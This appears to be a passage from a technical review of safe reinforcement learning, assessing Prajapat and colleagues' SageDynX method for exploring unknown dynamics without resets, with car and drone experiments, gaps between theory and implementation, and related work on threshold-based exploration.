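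Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car with four state components and a drone with six. Both had two inputs. The car had to follow a track, and the drone had to trace a heart shape in wind. One competing method never updated its initial model, and another explored for 1,000 steps with the car and 500 with the drone before pursuing the task. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX's cumulative regret, which measured how far the system was from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have taken it, was about a tenth of theirs on both tasks. The car and drone never violated a constraint. Planning one control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, about half a time step.

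These results support learning only what the task needs. The two-stage learner inevitably accumulated regret while it explored, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of its final model. The experiments mainly measured tracking, so they don't show how much of the reachable dynamics SageDynX learned.

The implementation also departs from the theory. The car and drone models used 9 and 21 known features instead of a GP with infinitely many, which makes learning much easier. The planner represented all plausible dynamics by 15 sampled functions, or 50 for the pendulum, and left out the extra safety margin that the theory requires for a finite sample. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for how many samples from the prior its safety proof needs. That number is 3.6 million with two state components, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and a 0.7% chance that a random draw for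 one component stays close to the prior mean everywhere.

### Enough information or the most

The threshold rule doesn't require the most informative trajectory. For the proof, a run needs only one sample at the threshold, which gives just 0.00016 nats when ε_c = 0.1, the multiplier is 8.8 and the noise variance is 0.1. The theorem's bound is the same for a run that gives a thousand times as much information.

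This can help or hurt, depending on ε_d. In the earlier example, a robot that maximised information toured a circuit of ten slightly uncertain spots twice before it visited a chamber with variance 1. With a confidence multiplier of 2, the widths are 0.9 at each spot and 4 in the chamber. If ε_d is 1, only the chamber qualifies, so the robot goes there first. If ε_d is 0.5, the circuit qualifies too, and a planner that accepts any valid plan could send the robot around the circuit five times before it had to send it to the chamber.

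Prajapat and colleagues suggest maximising the sum of the widths along the path to speed up exploration. If the sum exceeds T · ε_d, at least one step must meet the threshold ε_d. If no plan's sum reaches ε_d, no step of any plan can meet it. Between these two values, the learner still has to check the individual widths against the threshold, because a plan with one wide step can have the same sum as a plan with many narrow ones.

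The guarantee addresses the obstacle Berkenkamp described in 2019, which was to bound how often a learner gathers data before it knows enough to act. The proof needs only a minimum amount of information per run, and Prajapat and colleagues show how to get it without resets on a system whose dynamics are unknown. The guarantee does not establish how well the most informative trajectory works, and it gives no reason to prefer maximising mutual information over any other way of meeting the threshold. A learner can still maximise mutual information among the plans that meet the threshold, and the theorem will apply. The result solves the theoretical problem that matters most for safe learning, although its constants are impractical.

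The recent paper *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses similar ideas in episodes with resets, and also makes exploration a constraint. Its learner pursues reward and changes its plan only when the resulting trajectory would not be informative enough. This avoids having to choose a weight for an exploration bonus. The paper proves that the learner stays within its expected-cost budget and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes, under a condition on γ_n that excludes the same pendulum as ActSafe's condition.

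*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has the learner fall back on a known safe policy when its model is too uncertain. The learner may at first classify even the best safe policy as unsafe, so the proof bounds the uncertainty along that policy's trajectory by the uncertainty along runs that switch to the fallback. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the method's average loss per episode goes to zero, but the kind of exploration reward it uses is often sensitive to its settings.

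With the threshold rule, it is hard in practice to know when to stop. The learner has finished exploring only when no safe plan reaches an informative pair under any plausible dynamics, and an ordinary planner can't prove this for a nonlinear system. If the planner misses the only route to the chamber, the learner stops too early. The system stays safe, but the guarantee of full exploration no longer holds.
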